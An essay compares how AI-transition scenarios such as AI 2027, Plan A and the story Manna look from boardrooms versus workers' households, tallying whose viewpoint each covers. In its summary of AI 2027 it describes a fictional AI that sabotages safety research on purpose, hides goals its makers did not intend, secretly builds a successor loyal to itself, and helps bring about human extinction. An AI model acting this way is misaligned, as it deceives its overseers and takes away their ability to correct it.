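# Who Tells the Story of the AI Transition: Labs and Governments, or Workers and Households

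## What a vantage point is and why it matters in stories about the future

The AI transition is the period between today's AI and a world in which AI does most of the work that people now do. Nobody knows how it will go, and people often think about it by telling stories. Forecasters write them with dates, civil servants write them to test policies, investors write them as memos, and novelists write them as fiction. Some follow company leaders and security officials as they decide what to build and whom to tell. Others follow people who lose work, along with their families and towns.

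A vantage point is the social position from which someone tells a story about the future, such as a boardroom or the kitchen of a family that has lost an income in the past year. It limits what readers see and what the people in the story can know and decide. Two writers can agree about the technology, the year and the unemployment rate and still leave readers with very different ideas of what happened if one of them describes only the boardroom.

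### Who speaks, who sees, who acts, who wrote it

Readers easily confuse four roles. The narrator tells the story. The viewpoint character, who may or may not be the narrator, is the person through whose eyes and knowledge the reader follows it. The third role belongs to the people in the story who can change what happens, and the fourth to the author, who is outside the story.

The French literary theorist Gérard Genette, in *Narrative Discourse*, complained that critics kept confusing the question "who sees?" with the question "who speaks?". Watson narrates Sherlock Holmes and an unnamed voice narrates Hercule Poirot, but in both cases the reader watches the detective from outside and has to wait for the solution. Similarly, Ishmael tells *Moby Dick* as "I", while an outside voice tells Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and calls its hero, Strether, "he", but in both books the reader sees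 what the character sees. Genette borrowed a rough test from the critic Roland Barthes. If a passage can be rewritten in the first person by changing only the pronouns, the reader is inside that character's view. "Bond saw a man in his fifties" passes. A sentence in which the clink of ice "seemed" to awaken something in Bond fails, because only an onlooker would say "seemed".

Genette called the "who sees?" side focalization, and he thought of it mostly as a matter of information. A narrator can tell more than a character knows, exactly as much, or less. Theorists have argued about the term since, and one objection, which the handbook entry *Focalization* credits to the scholar Kablitz, matters a good deal for stories about AI. Suppose a novel opens with a woman's name, whom she married and how long she has lived in town. She knows all of that, but nobody would say the opening is told from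 her point of view, because it doesn't show events as she perceives and feels them. Similarly, a forecaster can report only things a laid-off clerk would know, such as her severance pay and the date her office closed, without telling anything from her point of view.

A reader can also understand more than the viewpoint character does. Genette's best example is *What Maisie Knew*, another novel by James, which stays almost entirely in the viewpoint of a little girl. She doesn't understand what the adults around her are doing, but the reader works it out. A writer who stays in the kitchen can likewise let readers guess at what happens in the boardroom, but only from what reaches the kitchen.

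The handbook entry *Narrator* lists three separate functions that any narrative needs: doing, seeing and saying. In a story about a chief executive, one person may well perform all three. A worker who narrates her own redundancy sees and says plenty, but may do almost nothing that changes the outcome.

An author's vantage point can differ from the narrator's. In *Manna*, a fast-food worker describes life under a software manager, but Marshall Brain, who wrote the story, founded the website HowStuffWorks. However well a technology founder writes a worker's voice, the result isn't a worker's testimony. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, recounts the next few years in a single confident voice, although the people who wrote it held different views about when those events would come.

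How much an author's position shapes the text is open to dispute. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, one party to the argument points out that he left over safety. The reply is that leaving proves he seriously disagreed on at least one matter, but doesn't show where the rest of his working assumptions came from. This seems right, but it only helps a reader decide which assumptions to check. Determining whether any inherited assumption is false takes separate evidence.

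### What the writer wants the reader to believe

Stories about the future come in several forms. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 studies that used scenarios to explore new technologies and noted that the method has no unified terminology. The most useful classification is still the one in *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006), which sorts scenarios by what their user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

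A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of a possible future that its authors offer as a serious guess or planning aid. *AI 2027* is the best-known one about AI. Its authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy", though they can't have expected every detail to come true. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland described a trade-off in which vague claims are more likely to be right, but detailed ones give people something to argue with. If a story contains ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11% ($0.8^{10}$). Lifland put the chance that AIs would have the particular goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

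Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't help either. Lifland's example was some wild event with a 3% chance each month. Leaving it out is the best guess for any single month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is $1 - 0.97^{24}$, or about 52%, so a story with no wild events is slightly less likely than not. The authors wanted readers to take the broad outline as likely, meaning the rough timing, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend, and heavy government involvement.

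Even the scenario's basic timeline is easy to misread. The AI 2027 website describes the scenario as a "best guess", while Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people might think of it as an 80th-percentile fast case. Both can be true of the date. The authors' modal year (the most likely single year) was 2027, but a long tail of late possibilities made their medians (the year by which they gave even odds) later. "Best guess" therefore doesn't mean "as likely as not by 2027".

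An all-knowing narrator makes it easier to mistake a forecast for fact. Novelists have long used anonymous narrators who know everything, including the future, and readers of a novel have no grounds to object, so if the narrator reports that the stock market rose by 30%, it rose. In a forecast the same sentence is a guess, though nothing in its grammar shows this.

Readers of a planning scenario have to accept only that the future it describes is coherent and could happen. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, describes five futures for policymakers and gives no likelihoods. It leaves out any UK government response so that officials can test their own policies against each future. The method began with a 2023 set, whose makers took five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They discarded the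 incoherent ones until 13 remained, then had experts vote for the final five.

*AI 2040* addresses the third of Börjeson's questions, how to reach a target. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a follow-up to the team's *AI 2027*. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team labelled it a recommendation rather than a prediction, and wants people to agree that this should be tried and to believe it is feasible.

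Fiction is usually thought to invite readers to imagine, while a forecast or a history invites them to believe. Yet fiction still stirs real feelings, a puzzle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with readers who pity Anna Karenina while knowing that she does not exist. Plenty of nonfiction also invites readers to picture things vividly, and forecasters do this on purpose. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing or real to people than an abstract argument does. A forecast can therefore move readers through both its reasons and its scenes, but only the reasons bear on whether it's true.

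### One cheap agent, four positions

An invented case shows what the choice of position does. A company named Larkfield has built an AI agent that handles an insurance claim from start to finish. It reads the form, checks the policy, asks for missing papers and drafts the decision. Larkfield plans to rent it out for $300 a month. A claims clerk costs an insurer about $5,000 a month. (*AI 2027* has a comparable moment, the release of a model ten times cheaper than the last, under the heading "AI Takes Some Jobs".)

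In January a member of Larkfield's board reads a forty-page paper. It contains the test results, the price, a guess that the nearest rival is ten weeks behind, and a slide on the 240,000 clerical jobs in the country that the agent could do. She can vote to release the agent, to wait, to charge more, or to sell only to customers who accept conditions. She can't name any of the clerks, and she doesn't know that the agent mishandles claims in which two people share a policy, because nobody has run it in a working claims office yet.

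In February the company briefs a government security official. He wants to know whether software that can fill in forms can also break into the systems behind them, and the company gives him a technical annex that no outsider will read. He can ask for a delay or stronger safeguards, or take the matter to a minister. Even if he notices the slide with 240,000 on it, he can do little about it, because jobs are the responsibility of a different ministry, which nobody has briefed.

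An investor learns about the agent from the public price list on 3 March, the day of its release. She owns shares in an insurer with 2,000 claims clerks. She calculates that replacing each clerk with one agent would save $4,700 a month per clerk, or about $113 million a year. She could buy or sell shares, but instead she asks the insurer's chief executive on the May earnings call when the savings will arrive.

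One of those 2,000 clerks works in a regional office, and her husband drives a school bus. In March they scroll past a headline about the release. In June her manager asks her to check drafts from a new tool, and she becomes the first person anywhere to spot the shared-policy mistake, which she reports on a feedback form. In July a colleague retires and nobody replaces him. In August the couple renew their mortgage, counting on two incomes. In October she gets eight weeks' notice. They can look for other work at lower pay, retrain, move, complain to a union if there is one, or vote differently at the next election. A smaller mortgage would have helped them most, but they renewed theirs two months before they learned she would lose her job.

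The board member learned of all this nine months before the family did, but she didn't simply know more. The clerk knew something about the product that its makers did not, and could report it on a feedback form. The official understood the agent's dangers better than the investor did, but had less effect on the clerk's job than one question on an earnings call. The stories also cover different periods. One told from the boardroom would probably end with the release on 3 March, when almost nothing has happened to the family yet.

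Genette called a narrative that retells the same event from several positions "multiple focalization". His standard example was Robert Browning's poem *The Ring and the Book*, which recounts one criminal case as the murderer, the victims, the defence and the prosecution each perceive it. Few writers on AI attempt this, though researchers sometimes come close by experiment. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) gave every participant the same instructions for writing a story about AI and the news, and varied only the kind of main character.

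Most texts stick to one or two positions, so it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

- **Who knows, and when?** The date matters as much as the fact. The family had all the important information by October, when it was nearly useless.
- **Who decides?** This means a person with a real choice in front of them, whose choice alters what comes next. The board member qualifies. The clerk with her feedback form doesn't, or not unless somebody reads it.
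- **Who is only counted?** On the board's slide the clerk is one part in 240,000. An aggregate account, a story or model told in totals such as output, unemployment and share prices, has room for her only in this way. That is still something. GO-Science scores labour displacement on a scale from 1 to 5, and an official can act on a score.
- **Who is absent?** Somebody would have got the retiring colleague's desk. She never hears of the job, receives no notice and appears in no tally of layoffs. Even the family's own story leaves her out.

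### Displacement, bargaining and legitimacy

Three things in the Larkfield case recur in nearly every account of the AI transition. One is everyday displacement, the loss of work, income, status or routine as it reaches particular people and households. It includes the mortgage and the afternoon when the clerk has nothing left to check. An unemployment rate measures only some of this. It leaves out the months when she still had the job but could feel it shrinking.

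Elite bargaining is negotiation among company leaders, officials and governments over who controls AI and on what terms. A small example would be Larkfield agreeing in February to add safeguards in return for the official not asking for a delay. A large one occurs in *AI 2027*, where a committee of government and company people votes on whether to continue the race against China.

A decision-maker has legitimacy when the people affected accept its right to decide. This differs from popularity, since the clerk may hate the insurer's decision and still think it was the insurer's to make. This descriptive sense of the word goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Weber traced such acceptance to tradition, faith in particular leaders, or trust in legality, and thought it made a social order more stable than self-interest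 or habit could. Philosophers also use the word normatively, to mean that an authority meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe about it.

Surveys, protests and votes can provide evidence about legitimacy in the descriptive sense, but this sense has a weakness. If legitimacy is only a matter of belief, a lack of public say matters only once people notice it. The clerk's family have never heard of the February meeting where Larkfield and the official settled the terms, so they raise no objection to them.

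## Scenarios told from inside companies and governments

Meetings much like Larkfield's with the security official drive the plot of *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI agents, numbered from Agent-0, and keeps the best ones in-house to do the research that produces the next. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is trying to catch up. What happens at each stage depends on who knows how good the newest agent is.

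### Who finds out, and when

Until the end of 2026, the public isn't far behind OpenBrain. The company releases Agent-1 early that year, after competitors match its previous model, and later releases a version that costs a tenth as much. In January 2027, however, OpenBrain withholds its new model, Agent-2. Its safety team has found that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason, though the narrator adds that the company really wants the model for research. Within the United States, only Agent-2's makers, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials know what it can do. Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years also know, so the Chinese government probably knows more about Agent-2 than most members of Congress do.

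In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute. It does so because the executive branch is nearly the only body that can still stop it, and officials would be displeased to find out some other way. They are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, which is slightly worse than that of the best humans, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Somebody suggests nationalising OpenBrain. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to a full takeover, and the President turns to his advisers, who are tech industry leaders. They tell him that nationalisation would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. He only adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

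This is ordinary elite bargaining. A journalist might eventually obtain the amended contract, but would find little evidence outside the room of the option the President turned down, or that industry figures talked him out of it.

The new requirements come too late. China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and AI 2027 describes in a side box how the theft might happen. The thieves use an insider's login to copy the file in pieces from about 25 servers, roughly 4% from each, slowly enough to avoid a suspicious spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours. An older agent that monitors the network raises the alarm, company leaders tell the White House, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent that do little damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. The narrator never mentions the public learning of the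 theft, so two nuclear powers may be moving closer to war over something most of their citizens know nothing about.

America's allies do slightly better. Britain had an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company takes "deployment" to mean release to outside customers, so the agreement doesn't cover models used only inside OpenBrain. In August Washington finally gives its closest intelligence partners some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, because it may need their goodwill in a conflict. Meanwhile, fewer people at home have access. New security clearances push out some foreign staff and people with suspect political views. They also push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, because these employees might become whistleblowers.

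In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in which researchers argue that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The public first learns of Agent-4 from this leak. OpenBrain has not released Agent-4, Agent-2 or the full Agent-3 to the public.

### Six paragraphs out of 102

Excluding side boxes, captions and footnotes, the main text has 102 paragraphs before it splits into two endings, and six of them are mainly about the public.

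| Group | Paragraphs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and their AI systems | 61 | 60% |
| US government | 23 | 23% |
| China | 10 | 10% |
| The public | 6 | 6% |
| US allies | 2 | 2% |

Some paragraphs could be classified either way. The rule also slightly undercounts the public, because it counts a sentence about voters as White House coverage when the paragraph is about the White House. Even doubling the public's count of six would give it only about half as much space as the government.

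Even the entry headed "AI Takes Some Jobs" has only one paragraph about jobs; its other two cover the cheap new model and the Defense Department's contracts with OpenBrain. In the jobs paragraph, which is about 110 words long, the stock market rises 30%, junior software engineers face a turbulent job market while people who can manage teams of AIs make a lot of money, and business gurus tell job seekers to put AI on their résumés. The last half-sentence mentions a 10,000-person protest in Washington. No protester speaks or makes a specific demand, and the narrator traces no later event to the protest.

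The scenario returns to the public in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper relative of its best model. 25% of people approve of the company and 60% disapprove. Hiring of new programmers has almost stopped, and 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend. In August the White House tries to placate people with job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and goes back to focusing on the arms race. After the October leak, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The scenario covers the public briefly and almost entirely in aggregate, while most of the story follows people in meetings.

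*AI 2027* gives only one unemployment figure before the story splits, in a footnote that the count leaves out. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, while unemployment has risen by 1% in a year and is still within its historical range. If one job in ten was remote in 2024, AI would be doing 2.5% of all the jobs that existed then, and much of that doesn't show up as unemployment. The footnote mentions that AI has created some new jobs and that economists disagree. But some of the difference could be people like the one who would have replaced the retiring colleague at the insurer, or people who found other work at half the pay. Anyone telling the story from inside a household would have to decide which of these happened to the people in it.

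AI 2027 gives a close view of only one group of people losing their usefulness, the staff of OpenBrain. By June 2027 most of them have nothing left to contribute. Some haven't noticed and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams, while others sit and watch the performance scores climb. The best researchers still add something, but they often propose an idea and learn that the AIs tested it three weeks ago. They go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of progress, and they wear themselves out with longer hours because they know these are the last few months in which their labour matters. With a queue of insurance claims in place of the scores, this could be the clerk at her desk in August. AI 2027 describes displacement as people live through it, but only for AI researchers, perhaps because it was written by people who knew those workers best.

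The narrator isn't tied to any character's viewpoint and knows more than anyone in the story. Before OpenBrain finds the evidence, the narrator tells the reader that Agent-4 has goals its makers didn't intend. The AIs have names, while the invented humans are identified by job title. The narrator could have described a household at any point, so the 6% reflects a choice about what the story needed.

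### Two endings and one sentence about jobs

After the leak, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, which leads to human extinction. In the slowdown ending, two members vote differently and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after finding more evidence against it, and humanity survives.

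In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the narrator attributes the committee's vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears. But the same leak and backlash also come before the vote to continue in the other ending. No committee member takes a call from an angry constituent or worries aloud about a poll, so readers can't tell how the pressure reached the two swing members in one ending or why it failed to in the other. A summary on the *AI 2027* website does note that the company and defence officials making the choice would lose a lot of power by slowing down, which might have pushed them to continue. Even if *AI 2027* is right that a handful of insiders decide everything, it names public pressure as one of the causes without showing how it worked, which is a weakness.

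In the race ending, public opinion has one more chance to affect the outcome. In November 2027 China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American public mostly favours negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it's winning. He nods, and the US doesn't pause. By then Agent-4 has secretly built its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. The public gets access to Agent-5 in 2028, and people love it.

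Both endings describe mass unemployment in nearly the same words. People are losing their jobs, but AIs in government manage the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". Those AIs are on the public's side in the slowdown ending, but in the race ending they are stalling, and in mid-2030 their successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Repeating the sentence is defensible, since a family in 2028 couldn't tell which of the two worlds it was in. But the sentence also skips over the hardest part of everyday displacement. Generous payments could replace a clerk's wages within a month or two, but replacing her routine and her standing among colleagues would presumably take longer, and the narrator only asserts that she is happy.

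The slowdown ending covers working life in more detail. Congress sends displaced workers a few COVID-style payments, and later both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. New recruits go into factories where AIs watch them through cameras and tell them exactly how to install each piece of equipment. The scenario describes this arrangement, which is close to the premise of *Manna*, in a single sentence. By 2029 some people have makeshift government jobs and others live on the basic income. Some turn to religion or reject consumer goods as hippies did.

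It also has an election, which is the nearest thing to consent in either ending. In March 2028 OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%, and most people want AI development to stop. In May the company releases a smaller version of its new superhuman model, Safer-4, and instructs it to improve public feeling about AI. In July Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart negotiate a peace treaty whose public version is a decoy. The real terms divide the resources of outer space between the two AIs. The White House knows the real terms, but the public knows only the decoy and celebrates it. At town halls in September people ask the Vice President, who is running for President, who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of experts without giving details. His opponent wants Congress to have control. The public is "mostly mollified", and in November the Vice President wins easily.

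The government has legitimacy in Weber's sense, and voters confirm it at the ballot box. But they have accepted terms they haven't seen, after months of contact with a product that OpenBrain instructed to win them over. A philosopher using the normative sense of legitimacy would have trouble calling this consent. AI 2027 acknowledges the problem in a closing passage headed "So who rules the future?" It leaves open whether the committee hands its power to Congress or keeps it for good, and suggests that the members would probably have settled this conflict among themselves by 2028 without outsiders knowing. It also states that its authors don't endorse many of the choices made in either ending.

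### Who agrees to Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the team's recommendation, starts from much the same world. The team puts the chance that it will happen at 3 to 15%, according to Timewell (2026), a company blog. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the scenario makes only good choices. All other governments behave as they realistically would, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests. Readers therefore have to accept that Washington chooses well, but they can still question whether China would sign.

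The deal relies on controlling chips. Only a few companies design or make the chips that advanced AI needs, and all of them are in America, in China, or in places that one of the two tightly controls. Both governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers. They find the chips already in use, most of which sit in data centres too big to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. All the chips go into data centres that the other side can audit. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. It then assumes that China cheats with the remaining 1.5%, and calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, meaning AI that improves itself faster and faster. The plan can't go on for ever, partly because of this risk and partly because treaties tend to collapse. In the early 2030s the two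 countries together raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of top human geniuses, and use AIs of that level to work on making stronger ones safe.

In Alexander's account, a wise President proposes all this and China accepts. These two governments negotiate the terms because their ability to build superintelligence gives them bargaining power. Voters may well have elected that President with AI in mind, but Alexander doesn't describe any vote on the terms. The rest of the world joins later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander admits that including them isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI, and calls it a nice gesture.

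The public seems to have more of a say in the citizen's dividend. Once AIs can take most white-collar jobs, Alexander writes, the electorate solves the problem with a yearly payment, which grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. It can grow 64-fold in two years because the team ties it to the production of computing power. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, an item on an investors' news feed, gives different figures, $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035, perhaps from another version of the plan. In Webull's account, the money comes from fees for permits to use computing power and robots, and goes to all American adults.

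The clerk and her husband end up rich on either set of figures, but the first year is harder to judge. Alexander's amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, so they show what the money would buy after most prices have fallen steeply. If prices had halved, $25,000 of buying power would arrive as $12,500 in actual dollars, and the couple would still owe their mortgage in actual dollars. A family with a mortgage payment due would raise this problem immediately, though policymakers could treat it as a detail to sort out later.

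The team acknowledges that the change would feel unpleasant, which is more candid than "happy to be replaced". Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and describe the upheaval as bewildering and scary even in this good future. The plan may help workers most by giving them more time. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen recommended spreading development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one, which the team expects to soften problems including massive job loss. Larkfield's clerk could have retrained with several years' warning instead of eight weeks'.

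Alexander himself asks why politicians would be so generous. The team answers that AI forecasters would be good enough for voters, officials and journalists to rely on when choosing between policies. These AIs could state convincingly that the recommended policies will work and that the alternatives lead to mass poverty or worse. This could improve how democracies make decisions, but it also makes consent depend on whether the advice is honest and whether people can tell. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some people object that an AI this powerful could talk humanity into anything, so following its advice would amount to letting it decide. The same objection applies to Plan A, which partly addresses it by having many advisers instead of one. A voter who can compare several forecasts is harder to fool, at least if the forecasters don't all share the same fault.

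The largest step comes around 2040. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that once "we" are very certain the AIs are aligned, "we" hand over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government. Human leaders keep control of everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them if somebody attempts a coup and tries to fire them for no reason. The "we" who judge the AIs trustworthy enough for this could be the two governments, a panel of scientists, the American electorate or the whole human race. This step would be the hardest in the plan to reverse, and Alexander's account doesn't identify anyone who agrees to it.

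The team wanted real policymakers in Washington to agree with them. They moved a discussion of how to auction off galaxies out of the main text because they worried that it would put those policymakers off.

### Two insiders in Europe

*Europe 2031*, published in June 2026, follows a Brussels policy worker and a company founder. Telling the story through such characters limits what the writer can report in a way that *AI 2027* and Plan A avoid. The narrator of *AI 2027* can describe what the White House and the Chinese leadership are thinking in neighbouring paragraphs, but a policy worker has to learn about both from a colleague, a leaked draft or the news, and what she hears may be late or wrong. Readers who follow her can see how little an insider knows on an ordinary day. Having two main characters also lets the scenario show the same rule as a protection to the policy worker and as a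 lost customer to the founder.

Brussels is also a useful setting because people who work on policy there are insiders at home but have no part in the negotiations that matter most. *AI 2027* devotes two of its 102 paragraphs to allies, and in them European leaders hold summits and accuse America of recklessness without affecting the vote. A scenario told by someone in Brussels could show what it's like to hold an official position and still learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper.

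But a policy worker and a founder both deal with AI in their jobs, and both can do something about it, by changing a draft or deciding whom to hire. They differ mostly in their opinions and interests. Somebody who loses her job because of the founder's product, or her landlord, would widen the range of positions much more than a second professional does.

### What can only be seen from inside

A family in the race ending would enjoy a cheerful Christmas in 2027, followed by new medicines, a very comfortable income and a peace treaty. In mid-2030 they would die within hours. A story told from the family's point of view would leave their deaths unexplained, because the causes are a committee vote and what Agent-4 hid from its testers.

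The narrator of *AI 2027* says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. The leak comes in October, which gives the public about two months to act, and the next presidential election is thirteen months after the leak, too late for voting to help. This is the best argument for telling the story from inside companies and governments. If insiders make the decisive choices in secret within a few weeks, a story about everyone else can describe the consequences in detail and still leave out their cause.

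MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about the technology. It praises the scenario for concentrating on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and treats the question of when the public gets access to human-level AI as a distraction from the real danger. In the story, what goes on inside OpenBrain and what its customers can buy drift far apart:

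| Month in the story | Speed-up of OpenBrain's research on algorithms | Its best model on public sale |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | 3 times | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | 4 times | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | 10 times | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | 25 times | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | about 50 times | Agent-3-mini |

With a speed-up of 10, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of progress on algorithms every month. Algorithms account for roughly half of all AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so the overall pace is about $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$ times normal (the scenario's own figure is about 5). Customers don't see this progress. For well over a year they get little beyond a cheaper version of Agent-1, so anyone who judged OpenBrain by its products would reasonably conclude that its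 research had stalled.

The first evidence that Agent-4 is dangerous also appears inside OpenBrain, where customers could not see it. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test the newer model, adds random noise to copies of it. Noise should make a model worse at everything, but the noisy copies get better at some safety research, as though the noise had disrupted an effort to do that work badly on purpose. Other tests, which read the model's internal activity, suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover oddly often. None of this is proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. An outsider who later heard that OpenBrain had "ignored warnings" would not know how ambiguous the warnings were or how much the company seemed to stand to lose by stopping.

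The committee's bargains are just as hard to see from outside. In the slowdown ending, its members agree that each can read all the others' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can get superhuman help in plotting against the rest. Later they give both political parties equal access to the AI for the election, partly from principle and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. Voters get a reasonably fair election but don't know that it depended on distrust among the ten or twenty people on the committee.

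MIRI considers the race ending the only realistic one and thinks the slowdown ending relies on wildly optimistic miracles. Someone who agrees will see little point in giving the protesters more room, since on that view they were never going to change the outcome. Someone who expects AI research to speed up less sharply will think the two months could easily be five years, enough time for elections, strikes and lawsuits. The disagreement about whose story to tell is therefore partly about speed, and *AI 2027* can't settle it. *AI 2027* starts from the view that a few people will decide the matter quickly and in secret, and it follows those people, so treating the resulting 6% as evidence that the public won't matter would be circular.

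In *AI 2027*, AI takes up 2.5% of America's power capacity by the end of 2026, and OpenBrain alone needs six gigawatts, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce. Data centres on that scale need land, permits, power lines and neighbours who will put up with them, which suggests that local people and officials could have had a say. *AI 2027* lists the electricity figures in a panel of key metrics next to the story. If the story had also covered the town where OpenBrain was building, the company would have had a harder time keeping its plans quiet, and a county planning board might have made at least one of the decisions.

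## Fiction told by workers, families and towns

*AI 2027* describes AI-supervised factories in a single sentence, while Brain's *Manna* (2003) spends two chapters on much the same arrangement. Its narrator, Jacob Lewis, is 15 and working at a Burger-G restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, when the company installs software named Manna to manage the staff.

### A voice in the headset

Manna runs on a PC in a back corner of the restaurant. It is connected to the cash registers, which lets it predict when the bins will fill up and the toilets will need cleaning, and to the time clock, which shows who is available to work. It splits every job into small steps and speaks them one at a time into a worker's headset. To clean the restroom, a worker named Jane puts out a warning cone and says "OK", props the door open and says "OK", then fetches the bucket and mop. Afterwards Manna may send her colleague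 Lisa to check whether Jane missed anything.

Jacob finds this creepy for about a day and then quite likes it. Manna never yells and it plays music, and the shift goes quickly. His father, an airline pilot, comes in for lunch and asks how Manna works. Jacob recites the eleven instructions he got for one bin, from fetching the new bags to moving on to the next bin, and his father tells him he is "nothing but a piece of a robot". Jacob says he has two minutes of his break left and goes back to his station.

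He no longer has any say in how he does the job or what he does next. But Burger-G hasn't fired anyone who works on the restaurant floor, and a survey of the crew that summer would probably have found them content. A visitor with a different job sees the danger before they do, so the people living through a change may not be the first to understand it.

Burger-G then installs Manna nationwide and cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves nearly $100 million a year, or about $33,000 per job. Tighter staffing and getting more work out of the crew save another $150 million, so a count of dismissed managers would miss the source of 60% of the savings.

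Other employers follow because they have to compete. Jacob's friend Brian works at a giant discount store, where Manna has him walk the aisles for six or eight miles a day, straightening goods and looking for shoplifters. He never meets another employee, because the software staggers everyone's routes, breaks and arrival times. Brian guesses that this is to stop them wasting time chatting. No one in the chapters about headsets hears the designers' reasons.

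Brain describes the software's growing powers version by version:

| Version | What Manna starts to do | What a worker loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Assigns every step of every task and sets the hours | A say in how to do the work |
| 2.0 | Phones and emails staff, and calls in extra people | Time off that is reliably free |
| 3.0 | Dismisses people | A manager to plead with |
| 4.0 | Enforces average times for each task | Any slack in the day |

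Each of Manna's powers makes the others worse for workers. When one worker arrives late, Manna has him work normally for half an hour, then sends him to the back of the store, where a guard is waiting with his dismissal papers. After that, the other workers take Manna's calls on their days off more seriously. Manna asks "Can you help?", which means "can you be here in less than ten minutes?", and anyone who says no too often loses the job.

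Manna's average times are a harsher standard than they sound. Manna tells a worker who took 4 minutes 10 seconds over a task that the industry average is 3 minutes 30, and it dismisses people who consistently lag. Brain doesn't go into the arithmetic, but somebody is always slower than average, and dismissing the slowest workers can lower the average for everyone else. Suppose five cleaners take 3:00, 3:15, 3:30, 3:45 and 4:00, an average of 3:30. If the two slowest are dismissed and not replaced, the average falls to 3:15, and the cleaner who takes 3:30 is now lagging without having slowed down.

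Manna does the most damage once the systems at different companies start exchanging records, because a worker's main bargaining power is the ability to leave. By this point Manna manages about half the workers in America, and any company's system can look up how late, slow or untidy an applicant was in the last job. Somebody who quits will apply to another company that uses the same software, has the same records on her and pays the same minimum wage. With plenty of unemployed people waiting, no company has a reason to offer more. This is close to what economists call monopsony, a labour market with only one buyer, even though thousands of companies are hiring. Professionals are also at risk, as hospitals divide heart surgery into stages and train cheaper technicians for each, with one surgeon overseeing five or ten operations.

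Jacob keeps his restaurant job until he has a master's degree and can teach, which he hopes will free him from Manna. That year computer vision becomes good enough for robots. Within a few years Burger-G is testing a fully robotic restaurant on the original site in Cary, where Manna instructs the robots as it once instructed Jacob. The company had spent years breaking the work into steps so small that nobody needed to think about them, which presumably made the work easier to hand over to robots.

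Jacob becomes an administrator and keeps his job longer than most people, but Manna dismisses him one Friday afternoon. A robot asks whether he has other work, anyone who will take him in, or any means of support it doesn't know about. It already knows that his bank account is close to zero, that he leases nearly everything he has, and that he can't make the next rent payment. A bus takes him to state housing, a windowless brown cube named Terrafoam after its cheap building material, where he shares a room of five feet by ten. The building holds 153,600 people. If he walks too far from it, robots politely turn him back, each time with a different excuse, such as construction work or a rabid dog.

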